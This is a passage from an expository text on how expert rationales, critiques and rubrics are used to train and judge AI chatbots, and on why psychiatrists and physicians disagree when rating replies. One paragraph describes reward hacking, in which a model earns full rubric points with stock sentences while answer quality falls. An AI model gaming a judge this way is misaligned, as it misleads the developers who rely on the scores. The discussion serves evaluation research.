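A rationale explains why an expert chose one response over another, as in "A, because B gives no crisis line." A critique comments on one response and often suggests a correction, as in "Keep the question about the last three days, but add a crisis line." A rubric lists criteria for any response to a message, so an expert can write it before seeing any responses.

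A developer can fine-tune models on experts' rationales and critiques. To train an AI judge, the developer gives the model pairs of replies as input and, as the output to imitate, an expert's rationale followed by her choice. To train the chatbot, the developer can use a reply and its critique as input and the corrected reply as output. The danger is that a model may learn to write plausible expert rationales that have little influence on the verdicts that follow.

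Reasons can also be an input to a reward model. A model given a critique that points out the missing crisis line can more easily predict the first psychiatrist's low score. However, reinforcement learning produces thousands of new replies that no psychiatrist has read, and a critique of reply B is little help in scoring a reply with different mistakes. Another model therefore has to write the new critiques, and any errors it makes will affect the reward. Bakker and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their reward model each participant's opinion on the question, which applied to every draft statement.

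With a rubric, a judge can check each criterion separately and add up the results. Ismail and colleagues use this formula:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, from 1 for trivial to 5 for critical, and mᵢ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. They used the score to test models, but a developer can also use such a score as the reward in training.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on rubric-based rewards as an alternative to opaque rewards learned from preferences. They tested the models on a version of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. According to Scale AI's summary of the paper, their best method scored 0.319, compared with 0.249 for a baseline whose reward was a single rating without a rubric. That method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score instead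 of adding up separate checks. HealthBench also uses rubrics to mark answers, which may favour a model trained with them.

Rubric rewards also depend on AI judges applying the criteria as experts would. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three models each judged 552 times whether a response met a criterion, and they matched the clinicians' labels 93 to 95 per cent of the time. The clinicians marked 38 per cent of the criteria as met. If the models did so about as often, their kappa would be roughly 0.85 to 0.89, which is high. Agreement was probably raised somewhat because clinicians reconsidered any label that differed from the judgements of at least two models. Each criterion also had only one expert label, although physicians can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

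### A worked rubric

This is a possible rubric for the sleepless user's message, applied to the two replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of a crisis line | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about the last three days | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Acknowledges the exhaustion | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Says that it is an AI and not a professional | 2 | Met | Not met |
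| Suggests talking to a doctor | 1 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | **15** | **7/15 = 0.47** | **8/15 = 0.53** |

B wins by one point even though it misses the most important criterion. If the psychiatrists raised the weight of the crisis line from 5 to 7, A would win by 9 to 8. They still disagree after writing the rubric, but they can now see that they disagree about how much a crisis line matters relative to a good opening question. Reply C, which adds the crisis line to B, scores 13 out of 15 under the original weights.

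A rubric is also easier to correct than a set of labels. When the psychiatrists learn that the app always displays a notice about AI, they can delete the fourth criterion. A's score then falls to 5/13 (0.38) and B's rises to 8/13 (0.62). The developer can rescore every stored reply without asking anyone to vote again.

Adding up points is itself open to dispute, because a warm tone can then make up for a missing phone number. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, contrasts HealthBench's sum, in which points for one criterion can offset failure on another, with its own rule, which requires an answer to reach a threshold. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, sort desirable content into what an answer must have, should have and might have, but a single critical safety error fails the answer regardless of what else it gets right. The choice of scoring rule can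 therefore decide the question that divided the panel. If the psychiatrists treated the missing crisis line as a critical safety error, B would fail outright, and the second psychiatrist would have good reason to object.

A total score can also hide what a model gets wrong. In a study by Ismail and colleagues, models met 80 to 90 per cent of the trivial criteria but only 32 to 42 per cent of the critical ones. The study had only five clinical cases, which the team kept because models scored badly on them, and only ten trivial criteria. Even so, it illustrates how a response can look professional but omit information that a patient's safety depends on.

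During training, a model may learn to raise the judge's scores without improving its answers. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, reported in September 2026 that a judge's scores can keep rising while the true quality of the answers declines. In the case of the sleepless user, a chatbot could earn all 15 points with five stock sentences that no psychiatrist would send to a person in distress. The team says that a one-line change, inspired by a technique called dropout, reduces the problem and adds almost no overhead.

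### Rubrics as stored expert agreement

An expert's label on a pair of replies applies only to that pair. If she writes a rubric, a judge can apply her standards to new replies, even long after she has left the project. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Clinicians are now also writing rubrics for messages like the sleepless user's. DistressBench, which Scale Labs introduced in October 2026, has them for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm.

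How much agreement a rubric represents depends on how many experts endorsed it. Ismail and colleagues had a second clinician review each rubric for missing criteria and badly chosen weights, and they describe this as turning one expert's opinion into a specialty consensus. Two clinicians are weak evidence of a consensus across a specialty. HealthBench has a separate subset with 34 criteria that more than one physician validated, compared with 48,562 criteria in the full benchmark.

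Some developers write criteria that apply to many conversations, so that each one needs less expert time. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses items such as "The response suggests consulting healthcare provider" and a ban on inventing clinical details that the user hasn't reported. Under the first item, B would probably get credit for mentioning a doctor, although none of the three psychiatrists based their vote on that. General criteria can also miss the considerations that matter in a particular case.

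Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, checked what physicians had put into HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Of its 1,135 criteria, 985 concerned clinical facts or decisions. With Google's Gemini model and some manual checking, they looked for support in guidelines and similar authoritative documents:

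| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Supported | 881 |
| Absent from the documents | 67 |
| Contradicted by the documents | 28 |
| Gap in the evidence | 9 |

The supported criteria make up 89 per cent of the total, though Kaul and Khurshid claim only about 86 per cent. On either figure, most of the rubric records agreement that the profession had already written down. That is reassuring for a developer who worries about one physician's quirks, but it also means the developer is paying physicians to restate documents a model could read. Chen and colleagues instead used AI systems to generate 92 questions and 1,691 rubric items from a lung cancer guideline.

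Kaul and Khurshid suspect that physicians fall back on official documents when given an abstract grading task. Large studies of real practice find that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time. Some departures may come from ignorance or outdated training, and nobody would want those in a rubric. But some reflect good judgement, and a rubric drawn from guidelines will miss them.

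Their paper describes an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. She was taking furosemide, a diuretic, for the swelling, and it was worsening her potassium deficiency. Her physician recognised that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. He stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and treated her successfully. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service that cites guidelines, recommended a higher dose of furosemide. A criterion such as "increases the diuretic to treat fluid overload" would reward the wrong plan. The physician's rationale, that the swelling came from the diltiazem, would also show a model when to expect an exception.

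The 28 contradicted criteria may include both mistakes and exceptions of this kind, and a rubric without reasons gives no way to tell them apart. Ismail and colleagues require a justification for every criterion and, where appropriate, a guideline source. Another expert could then check whether a physician had misremembered the guideline or had a reason to depart from it.

### Fitting rubrics to what experts write

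Researchers at Meta tried to obtain experts' criteria without asking the experts to state them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as reinforcement learning with rubrics aligned with human experts. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports the experiments that Meta described in a blog post that September.

The team removed a section, such as the introduction, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement. AI judges preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the replacement scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise deliberate omissions, so detailed criteria did not protect against poor taste in the model that wrote them.

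Meta's method treats the expert's text as evidence of what the criteria should be:

1. Collect passages by human experts and have a model write alternatives.
2. Revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages score higher than the alternatives.
3. Train the writing model to score well on the new rubrics.
4. Repeat the process with the improved model's writing.

In an early trial with 52 paper sections, the team subtracted the model's score from the human score on held-out validation papers. Over seven rounds of revision, this gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76, turning positive in the fourth round. The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,243 sections from 561 papers. The best version's lowest score across three learned rubrics was 9.60, on a scale where human writing scores 10.

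The human evaluation was small. In blind comparisons based on their own papers, the project's researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2. Readers of short stories preferred it 19 times to 1. Chance can't plausibly explain these results, but 18 of the 38 judgements came from the project's own researchers. The judgements also show only that the trained model improved on the untrained one, not that people like its writing as much as an expert's. On Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

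The method also assumes that the experts' text is better and searches for criteria that favor it. These criteria may be the experts' real standards, or they may reflect an incidental feature that distinguishes human writing from a model's. A person would have to read the learned rubrics to find out, and this kind of check is very difficult with an ordinary reward model.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses edits as another record of what experts do. It describes reward models for writing quality built from these edits, and its experts' judgements matched the models' preferences. An editor can show her standard by striking out a cliché, without having to define what a cliché is. Similarly, a study could let each of the psychiatrists rewrite reply A and keep both versions.

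### Whether experts can state their reasons

Edits and finished texts are attractive because some expertise is tacit, meaning that a person can use it without being able to put it into words. An expert's rationale may therefore be a sincere but poor description of how they decided. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated criteria help a model predict an expert's scores.

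Nine experts, three from language-processing research and six from the IT industry, had scored AI-generated business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for the scores they gave some example proposals. Lin and colleagues used model editing to put this information into LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model. Model editing changes selected parameters directly, and researchers mostly use it to correct individual facts. They then counted how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert.

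| Expert | Accuracy with background only | Accuracy with criteria added | Accuracy with criteria and reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| B | 31.9% | 29.0% | 26.1% |
| C | 23.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| D | 20.3% | 20.3% | 15.6% |
| E | 22.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| F | 28.2% | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| G | 31.7% | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| H | 34.4% | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| I | 38.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |

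Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Adding the reasons as well produced the same split, but the average drop in accuracy grew from about three points to about five. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can put into words only part of what guides their scores.

This pattern rests on small numbers. The size of the steps in the percentages implies 40 to 150 test scores for most experts, so the declines for C and F probably come from one changed prediction each. If the criteria had made no difference and each of the eight changes had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

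A bigger problem is that the experts described their criteria after they had finished scoring, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may be rationalisations. The experts' standards may also have changed. When the team asked for new scores on some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent stayed the same, and the rest shifted by one point, though the sample may have been as small as eight scores. A model that matches expert I's scores 38.6 per cent of the time may therefore match them about as often as the expert would if asked to score again. But across all experts, the edited model was at least two points off in 41.6 per cent of cases, which never happened when the experts rescored the proposals.

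Model editing is also an odd way to use an expert's reasons. The experiment didn't try putting the expert's criteria in a capable model's prompt, or having a judge check them one at a time, as with a rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model released in 2024 may have been unable to absorb a page of advice through a technique designed for facts. The study is good evidence that more explanation doesn't always improve predictions, but much weaker evidence that experts can't explain their judgments.

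Another of its results suggests where explanations might work. The edited models averaged 33 to 36 per cent accuracy on technical validity, market size and specificity, but below 10 per cent on competitive advantage, the need for the product and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues note that the harder qualities call for outside knowledge or value judgements. Similarly, it is easy to check from the text whether a response gives the number of a crisis line, but harder to check whether it makes the user want to keep talking, which is closer to what the second psychiatrist cares about.

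### An untested design for recording reasons

A developer could avoid the timing problem by asking for reasons at the moment of judgement. Phan, an independent researcher, proposes a procedure for this in the self-published paper *The Judgment Paradox*. Three, five (the default) or seven experts would first work alone. Each would assess one or more responses, choose a main reason from a fixed list (such as accuracy, safety or tone), rate their confidence and write a brief justification. They would then read one another's anonymous answers and explain in writing why they agree or disagree with each.

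The resulting record, which Phan calls a Rich Annotation Object, would store every judgement separately. For contested questions, Phan recommends fine-tuning on example answers that express the right degree of uncertainty, because reinforcement learning tends to push a model towards one confident answer.

Phan says that the procedure is "not empirically tested", proposes a pilot study and lists nine predictions along with the results that would refute them. The procedure takes each expert much more effort than voting, and Phan expects boilerplate from experts who have no incentive to write carefully. Requiring people to justify their agreement might also produce more elaborate rationalisations, which would worsen the difficulty that Lin and colleagues describe.

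The fixed list of reasons could hide disagreement too. All three psychiatrists might choose "safety" for different reasons. The first might think the user needs a crisis line, the second that a user who leaves gets no help, and the third that someone might mistake a chatbot for a professional. Only their written justifications would show that they disagree about what would keep the user safe.

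## Does expert disagreement come from principles or from particular cases?

The three psychiatrists in the example each have a settled view of what a chatbot should do for a distressed user, so anyone who knows their views can predict their votes. Real experts may disagree for other reasons. One may read the sleepless user's message as suicidal and another as exhausted, even though they agree on how to reply to a suicidal user. Or a psychiatrist may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday because the choice is close.

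These cases illustrate differences of principle, case-specific differences and inconsistency. They call for different responses from a developer, and they leave different traces in the data:

| Source of disagreement | If the expert judges the same reply again | Do her votes on similar replies predict this one? | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of principle | Same answer | Yes | Choose a standard, or keep both |
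| Case-specific difference | Same answer | No | Supply missing facts, or ask more experts about that case |
| Inconsistency | The answer may change | No | Average repeated judgements |

Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about the main source of expert disagreement. Jafari and colleagues attribute disagreement among psychiatrists to principles, while an analysis of physicians' judgements in HealthBench attributes it to particular cases.

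### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models answered 90 messages each. The three psychiatrists practised using the scoring rubric together for 90 minutes. Each then scored all 360 replies on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each one. Afterwards the team interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

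Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC for a single rater ran from 0.087, on whether the reply made its limits as an AI clear ("boundaries"), to 0.295 on active listening. From the interviews, the team inferred three clinical outlooks:

- Expert A puts safety first. A's opening question about any reply was whether it could hurt someone, and replies that avoided harm generally passed.
- Expert B puts engagement first. A reply can be safe and still fail if it is so cold that the user closes the chat.
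- Expert C stresses culture and circumstances. A chatbot can't know how isolated a user is or whom they might turn to, so C wanted it to state its limits openly.

The boundaries scores are the best evidence that disagreement comes from principles. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in the interview that only replies reminding the user that they came from an AI, not a professional, had earned a high score. Expert A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. C was evidently applying a rule, and applied it so consistently that this is a clear difference of principle.

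### Testing the principled explanation

Jafari and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical frameworks and not measurement error. Their own figures support this only in part. These are the average scores on five of the eight factors:

| Factor (5 is best) | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
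| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which the team takes to mean that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. But a constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative by itself, and raters A and C differ by 1.69 points on this factor. The ICC is low but positive, with a confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.123, so the three raters must, on average, have ordered the replies weakly in the same direction. The published averages and score distributions imply that removing each rater's constant strictness would give an ICC of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which is still poor but no worse than the other factors.

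The team also reports that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4, or 96 per cent. This is weak evidence of a direct clash, because C's score barely depended on A's. C gave a 2 to nearly every reply, including 169 of the 190 that A scored 3 or 5, or 89 per cent.

Some of the gap may come from the rubric. It describes a 2 as having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as clearly stating the chatbot's role and recommending professional care. Reply B to the sleepless user partly fits both descriptions, because it recommends a doctor but doesn't mention being an AI. Experts A and C could have agreed about everything in the reply and still scored it two points apart. Separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer and the referral would have isolated their disagreement, which is about whether a chatbot must always disclose that it is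 an AI.

The two harm factors cause a bigger problem. Jafari and colleagues treat high scores on them as meaning more harm, and conclude that C saw the replies as more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did. But their rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, which the scoring screen displayed next to each reply, C was the most lenient of the three on harm and B the strictest. B's strictness would also make sense, since B thinks a cold reply does damage by driving people away. Since opposite readings of the scores can both be explained, explanations fitted to three people warrant caution.

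The study also can't separate a school of thought from an individual, because it has only one person per outlook. A is a child and adolescent psychiatrist with four years' experience. B has treated adults for 13 years, and C has worked with both groups for eight and holds a PhD. Any of these differences could explain the scores. So could temperament or, as the team notes, a prior opinion on whether AI should do this work at all. The psychiatrists also described their outlooks after they had finished scoring, so the reasons they gave may not match their scores, as Lin and colleagues found with business experts.

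Finally, fixed standards don't explain the disagreement on every factor. The psychiatrists' average scores for active listening were within 0.4 points of one another, yet agreement was poor. Across all factors, B scored higher than C 37 per cent of the time, C scored higher than B 31 per cent of the time, and they tied on the rest. Which of them was stricter depended on the factor and the reply. Part of this may be case-specific judgement and part inconsistency, but each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the data can't separate the two. Jafari and colleagues list the single scoring among their limitations, and it weakens their claim to have ruled out measurement error.

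The researchers provide what they call an existence proof that qualified experts can train together on a rubric and still apply incompatible rules, at least on one factor that matters for safety.

#### The most disputed replies

If constant strictness were the only cause, the psychiatrists would have been about equally far apart on every kind of message. They weren't quite. The team measured the average distance of the three scores from their mean:

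| Risk in the reply | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal ideation | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colluding with delusions | 0.564 |
| Six other risks | 0.461 to 0.495 |

Psychosis, suicide and self-harm all divided the psychiatrists somewhat more than the other topics did. The paper's text describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed, but its table puts hallucinations slightly higher. Suicide and self-harm account for a fifth of all the replies and seven of the ten most disputed.

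The differences are small for a five-point scale. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD, the least disputed topic, is 0.137 points. Jafari and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022 for this gap, which would be weaker evidence if they chose the comparison from the 45 possible ones after seeing the averages. Still, the pattern suggests that disagreement depends on the case as well as the expert, even in the study that argues most strongly for principles.

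### 60,896 judgements on HealthBench

HealthBench gave physicians the narrower task of reading a conversation and a model's response and deciding whether the response met one written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. These judgements covered 29,511 cases, each made up of one conversation, one response and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases.

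The analysis divides the variance in the labels among the criterion, the physician and everything else. The criterion accounts for 15.8 per cent, because responses meet some criteria far more often than others. The physician accounts for only 2.4 per cent, which means that physicians differ little in leniency. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average says "met" about 7 percentage points more often. The remaining 81.8 per cent is the residual, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe as case-level disagreement.

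That description overstates the disagreement. The model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes differences between cases on which physicians agree. For example, if one response gives a crisis line and another doesn't, two physicians can agree that the first meets the criterion and the second doesn't, but the difference between the responses still adds to the residual variance.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians who judge the same case disagree about 22 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. About 61 per cent of the variance is therefore disagreement of some kind:

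| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Physician's general leniency | 2.4% |
| Residual: differences between cases on which physicians agree | about 23% |
| Residual: disagreement about the case | about 59% |

The same arithmetic gives a chance-corrected agreement of a little under 0.4 for the physicians, compared with a pooled ICC of 0.27 for the psychiatrists. The two groups used different scales, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the physicians don't seem to have agreed far more than the psychiatrists.

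#### Where principles could hide

The 2.4 per cent is also the wrong figure to use against Jafari and colleagues, because it measures only how lenient each physician is in general. Expert C was strict about boundaries and lenient about harm, so an average over both would make C look unremarkable. Such differences appear as an interaction between physician and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas mention in their limitations that adding an interaction term takes half of the criterion's share, or about 8 per cent of the variance, and leaves the residual unchanged. Together with general leniency, stable differences between physicians would then account for about 10 of the 61 points of disagreement, which is a minority but about four times the 2.4 points from general leniency alone.

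Even this estimate may be too low, because some of what a statistical model attributes to the case may come from a principle applied to a feature that nobody recorded. The second psychiatrist in the example cares about keeping the user in the conversation, so she dissents only when a reply is cold. Unless the analysis records which replies are cold, her dissents look like scattered reactions to individual cases.

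HealthBench's design also made disagreement over principles harder to detect. More than one physician had approved each of its 34 criteria, so the most contested standards were probably left out of the data. Physicians judged only whether a response met a standard, so the data can't show whether they would have chosen that standard themselves. A physician who thinks disclaimers are useless can still confirm that a response contains one.

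#### What the residual can't separate

The 59 per cent still combines case-specific differences with inconsistency. Single judgements aren't enough to separate the two, as was also true of the anonymous votes that Saravanan and colleagues analysed. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation with AI raters, because it can't separate the highest-order interaction from random error with only one observation for each combination of conditions.

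No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't directly show how much of the residual comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who re-examined the same sample with atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. From this they suggest that inconsistency could make up 20 to 40 per cent of the residual, but atypia is notoriously difficult to diagnose.

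Annotators can disagree with each other while remaining consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of model responses were, then rated some of them again after a long delay with the order reversed. The correlation between annotators was 0.69 for similarity of form but only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator's repeat ratings were highly consistent with their first ones, so carelessness does not explain most of the disagreement about meaning. This result may not carry over to judging clinical advice, which is a different task.

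### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out what makes a case contentious. No medical specialty differed reliably from any other. Dropping the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. A model that used features such as length and wording had an AUROC of 0.58 for predicting which cases physicians would dispute, and text embeddings did no better than guessing. A developer who wants to send only the contentious cases to a larger panel would struggle to find them from these features or embeddings.

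The clearest result came from labels that a separate group of physicians had added to some of the conversations. The labels distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce, as when a detail is missing or a question is ambiguous, from uncertainty in medicine itself.

| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
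| Medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or unclear information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares each row's odds of disagreement with those in the top row. The odds are 28 to 72 (0.39) when information is missing and 13.2 to 86.8 (0.15) when there is no uncertainty.

Real medical uncertainty made no difference. The physicians were judging responses, not choosing treatments, and two doctors who don't know which of two drugs works better can easily agree that a response should say so. Missing facts about a patient are harder to handle, because each doctor may imagine a different patient. As Expert B told Jafari and colleagues, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The interviews that support differences of principle therefore also contain evidence that disagreement comes from particular cases.

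The sleepless user's message leaves out facts such as the user's age, whether anyone else is at home and whether the user has attempted suicide before. If the psychiatrists silently assumed different answers, part of their disagreement would disappear once they learned these facts.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that supplying the information missing from a conversation would reduce disagreement, but their result is a correlation. Conversations with missing information may also be graded on different criteria, such as whether the response asked a suitable follow-up question, and those criteria could be harder to judge whatever the conversation contains. Among HealthBench's seven themes, physicians disagreed most on seeking context, at 30 per cent. The uncertainty labels also explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. To test the idea, researchers would have to add the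 missing facts to half the conversations and compare disagreement between the two halves.

### Clinicians who mostly agreed about suicide risk

Clinicians can often agree when they judge conversations about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of risk. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on five dimensions of safety, with an alpha of 0.77. All three gave the same rating 75 per cent of the time.

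The clinicians worked from a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. The form also settled the point that divided A and C, because a chatbot that never discloses that it is an AI gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm", whatever the rater thinks about disclaimers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) similarly reports that raters who weren't mental health experts reached substantial agreement on psychosis, the most disputed topic among the three psychiatrists, when they used criteria that clinicians had helped to write.

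High agreement of this kind doesn't refute Jafari and colleagues. With a detailed rubric, raters don't have to settle the dispute about disclaimers, because the people who wrote the rubric have already taken a side. The conditions in the suicide study also favoured agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric. They trained together and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The study shows that clinicians can apply one standard consistently, but it doesn't show that they would all have chosen that standard.

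The clinicians still disagreed in some cases. When two of them differed, the most common pair of ratings was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. This could reflect clashing principles, but a more mundane explanation is the scoring rule, under which a single harmful item on the form decides the rating for the whole dimension. If one clinician notices a missing crisis number that the other overlooks, that item alone will move the first clinician's rating from "best practice" to "high potential for harm".

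Each panel had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists, and the psychologist was rarely the one who dissented. If all three had been equally likely to dissent, the psychologist would have done so in about 38 of the 113 two-to-one splits, but the actual number was 7. Who is rating evidently still matters under a tight rubric, though with only two psychologists in the study, this could again reflect the individuals rather than their profession.

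How closely the same two experts agree can also depend on what they are asked to rate. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities, labeled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Kappa was 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse, differences that a single figure for "expert agreement" would hide.

### What each design can show

| | Psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | HealthBench physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Spring Health clinicians (Bentley and colleagues) |
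|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 186 | 6 |
| Material | 360 replies | 29,511 cases | 90 conversations |
| Judgement | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | Criterion met or not met | Five ratings, based on 30 items |
| Experts per item | 3 | Usually 2 | 3 |
| Same expert rates an item twice | No | No | No |

Every psychiatrist in the first study scored every reply, so the study describes three people precisely. It can show that C has a rule about disclaimers, but not how common that rule is among psychiatrists. HealthBench can show how much leniency varies across a large group of physicians. But 94 per cent of its cases have exactly two graders, so most disputes are ties, with no majority and no sign of which camp each physician belongs to.

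The rating scale also affects how much experts disagree. A rater's strictness affects nearly every score on a five-point scale, but only borderline cases on a yes-or-no criterion. For example, A and C would appear to agree if asked whether reply B says that it comes from an AI, since both would answer no, but they might give it a 4 and a 2 if asked to score its boundaries from 1 to 5. Part of the contrast between the two studies may therefore come from the questions used rather than from any difference between psychiatrists and other physicians.

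Developers publish even less evidence on this question. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious distress. They agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. This figure is hard to interpret because the page doesn't give the share of desirable responses. If half were desirable, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54, but if 80 per cent were, it would be only about 0.09 to 0.28. The page also doesn't break down the results by clinician or by case, so the disagreement could come from any of the three sources.

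### An experiment that could decide

To separate the sources of disagreement, a study would need many experts who all judge the same items more than once. It might recruit 40 psychiatrists, ten from each of four clinical orientations, so that no orientation is represented by just one person. Before seeing any replies, each psychiatrist would write down what they think a chatbot should do for someone in distress. Jafari and colleagues recommend declaring frameworks in advance. This prevents experts from coming up with a framework afterward to explain their scores.

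The psychiatrists would then compare 100 pairs of replies. Some pairs would differ in only one respect, such as a disclaimer or a crisis line, and a few would be identical, to catch inattention. Six weeks later, they would judge all the pairs again in a different order. The results might look like this:

| Votes compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same psychiatrist, first and second sitting | 10% |
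| Two psychiatrists with the same declared outlook | 30% |
| Two psychiatrists with different outlooks | 42% |

On these invented figures, inconsistency accounts for 10 points of disagreement, because even two people with identical leanings would differ that often. Another 20 points come from stable differences among people who share an outlook, and the last 12 come from the outlook itself. If the middle figure were 12 per cent instead of 30, Jafari and colleagues' explanation would look very strong. If the top figure were 28 per cent, both studies would have mistaken a lot of noise for stable differences between people.

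The 20 points could come from personal principles or from readings of particular cases, and the pairs that differ in one respect would help distinguish the two. If a psychiatrist's votes on nine disclaimer pairs predict her vote on the tenth, she has a standard of her own; otherwise, she is responding to something in the individual case. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) offers a statistical version of this check, estimating how severe each rater is on each criterion and, separately, how far the rater departs from that severity on each subject. A rater with large departures has no steady standard, and the second sitting would show whether the departures repeat.

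Half the psychiatrists would also see the missing facts about the user, such as age and previous suicide attempts. If they disagree with each other less than the other half do before any discussion, the facts are responsible.

The psychiatrists would discuss the pairs only after that, in groups of five, while a comparison group spent the same time rereading the pairs alone. Everyone would vote twice more, some weeks apart, to show whether any change lasts. That makes 400 votes per person, far less work than the 2,880 scores each of the three psychiatrists gave in the original study.

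If psychiatrists disagree because some of them overlooked a detail, discussion should reduce the disagreement, and separate groups should move towards the same answer. If they disagree on principle, the disagreement should mostly remain, even among those who can state the other side's case accurately. If each group reached agreement but the groups settled on different answers, a developer would have no more reason than before to think that psychiatrists share a standard.

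## Does discussion correct errors or spread them?

In the panel imagined earlier, the third psychiatrist switched from reply A to reply B when she learned that the app always displays a notice about AI. She might instead have switched because a colleague argued so well for B that she stopped worrying about disclaimers, or because both colleagues preferred B and she felt outnumbered. The stored label would be the same in each case, but a developer has more reason to trust a switch that followed a new fact than one that followed social pressure.

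| Why a judge switches | Effect on accuracy | Effect on the diversity of final judgements |
|---|---|---|
| She learns a fact she lacked | Rises, if the fact is true | Falls only where the missing fact caused the disagreement |
| An argument persuades her | Rises if right answers are easier to argue for, falls if wrong ones are | Falls where one side argues better |
| She yields to a majority or a confident speaker | No better than counting votes or trusting the most confident judge | Falls on every question, including those the majority gets wrong |

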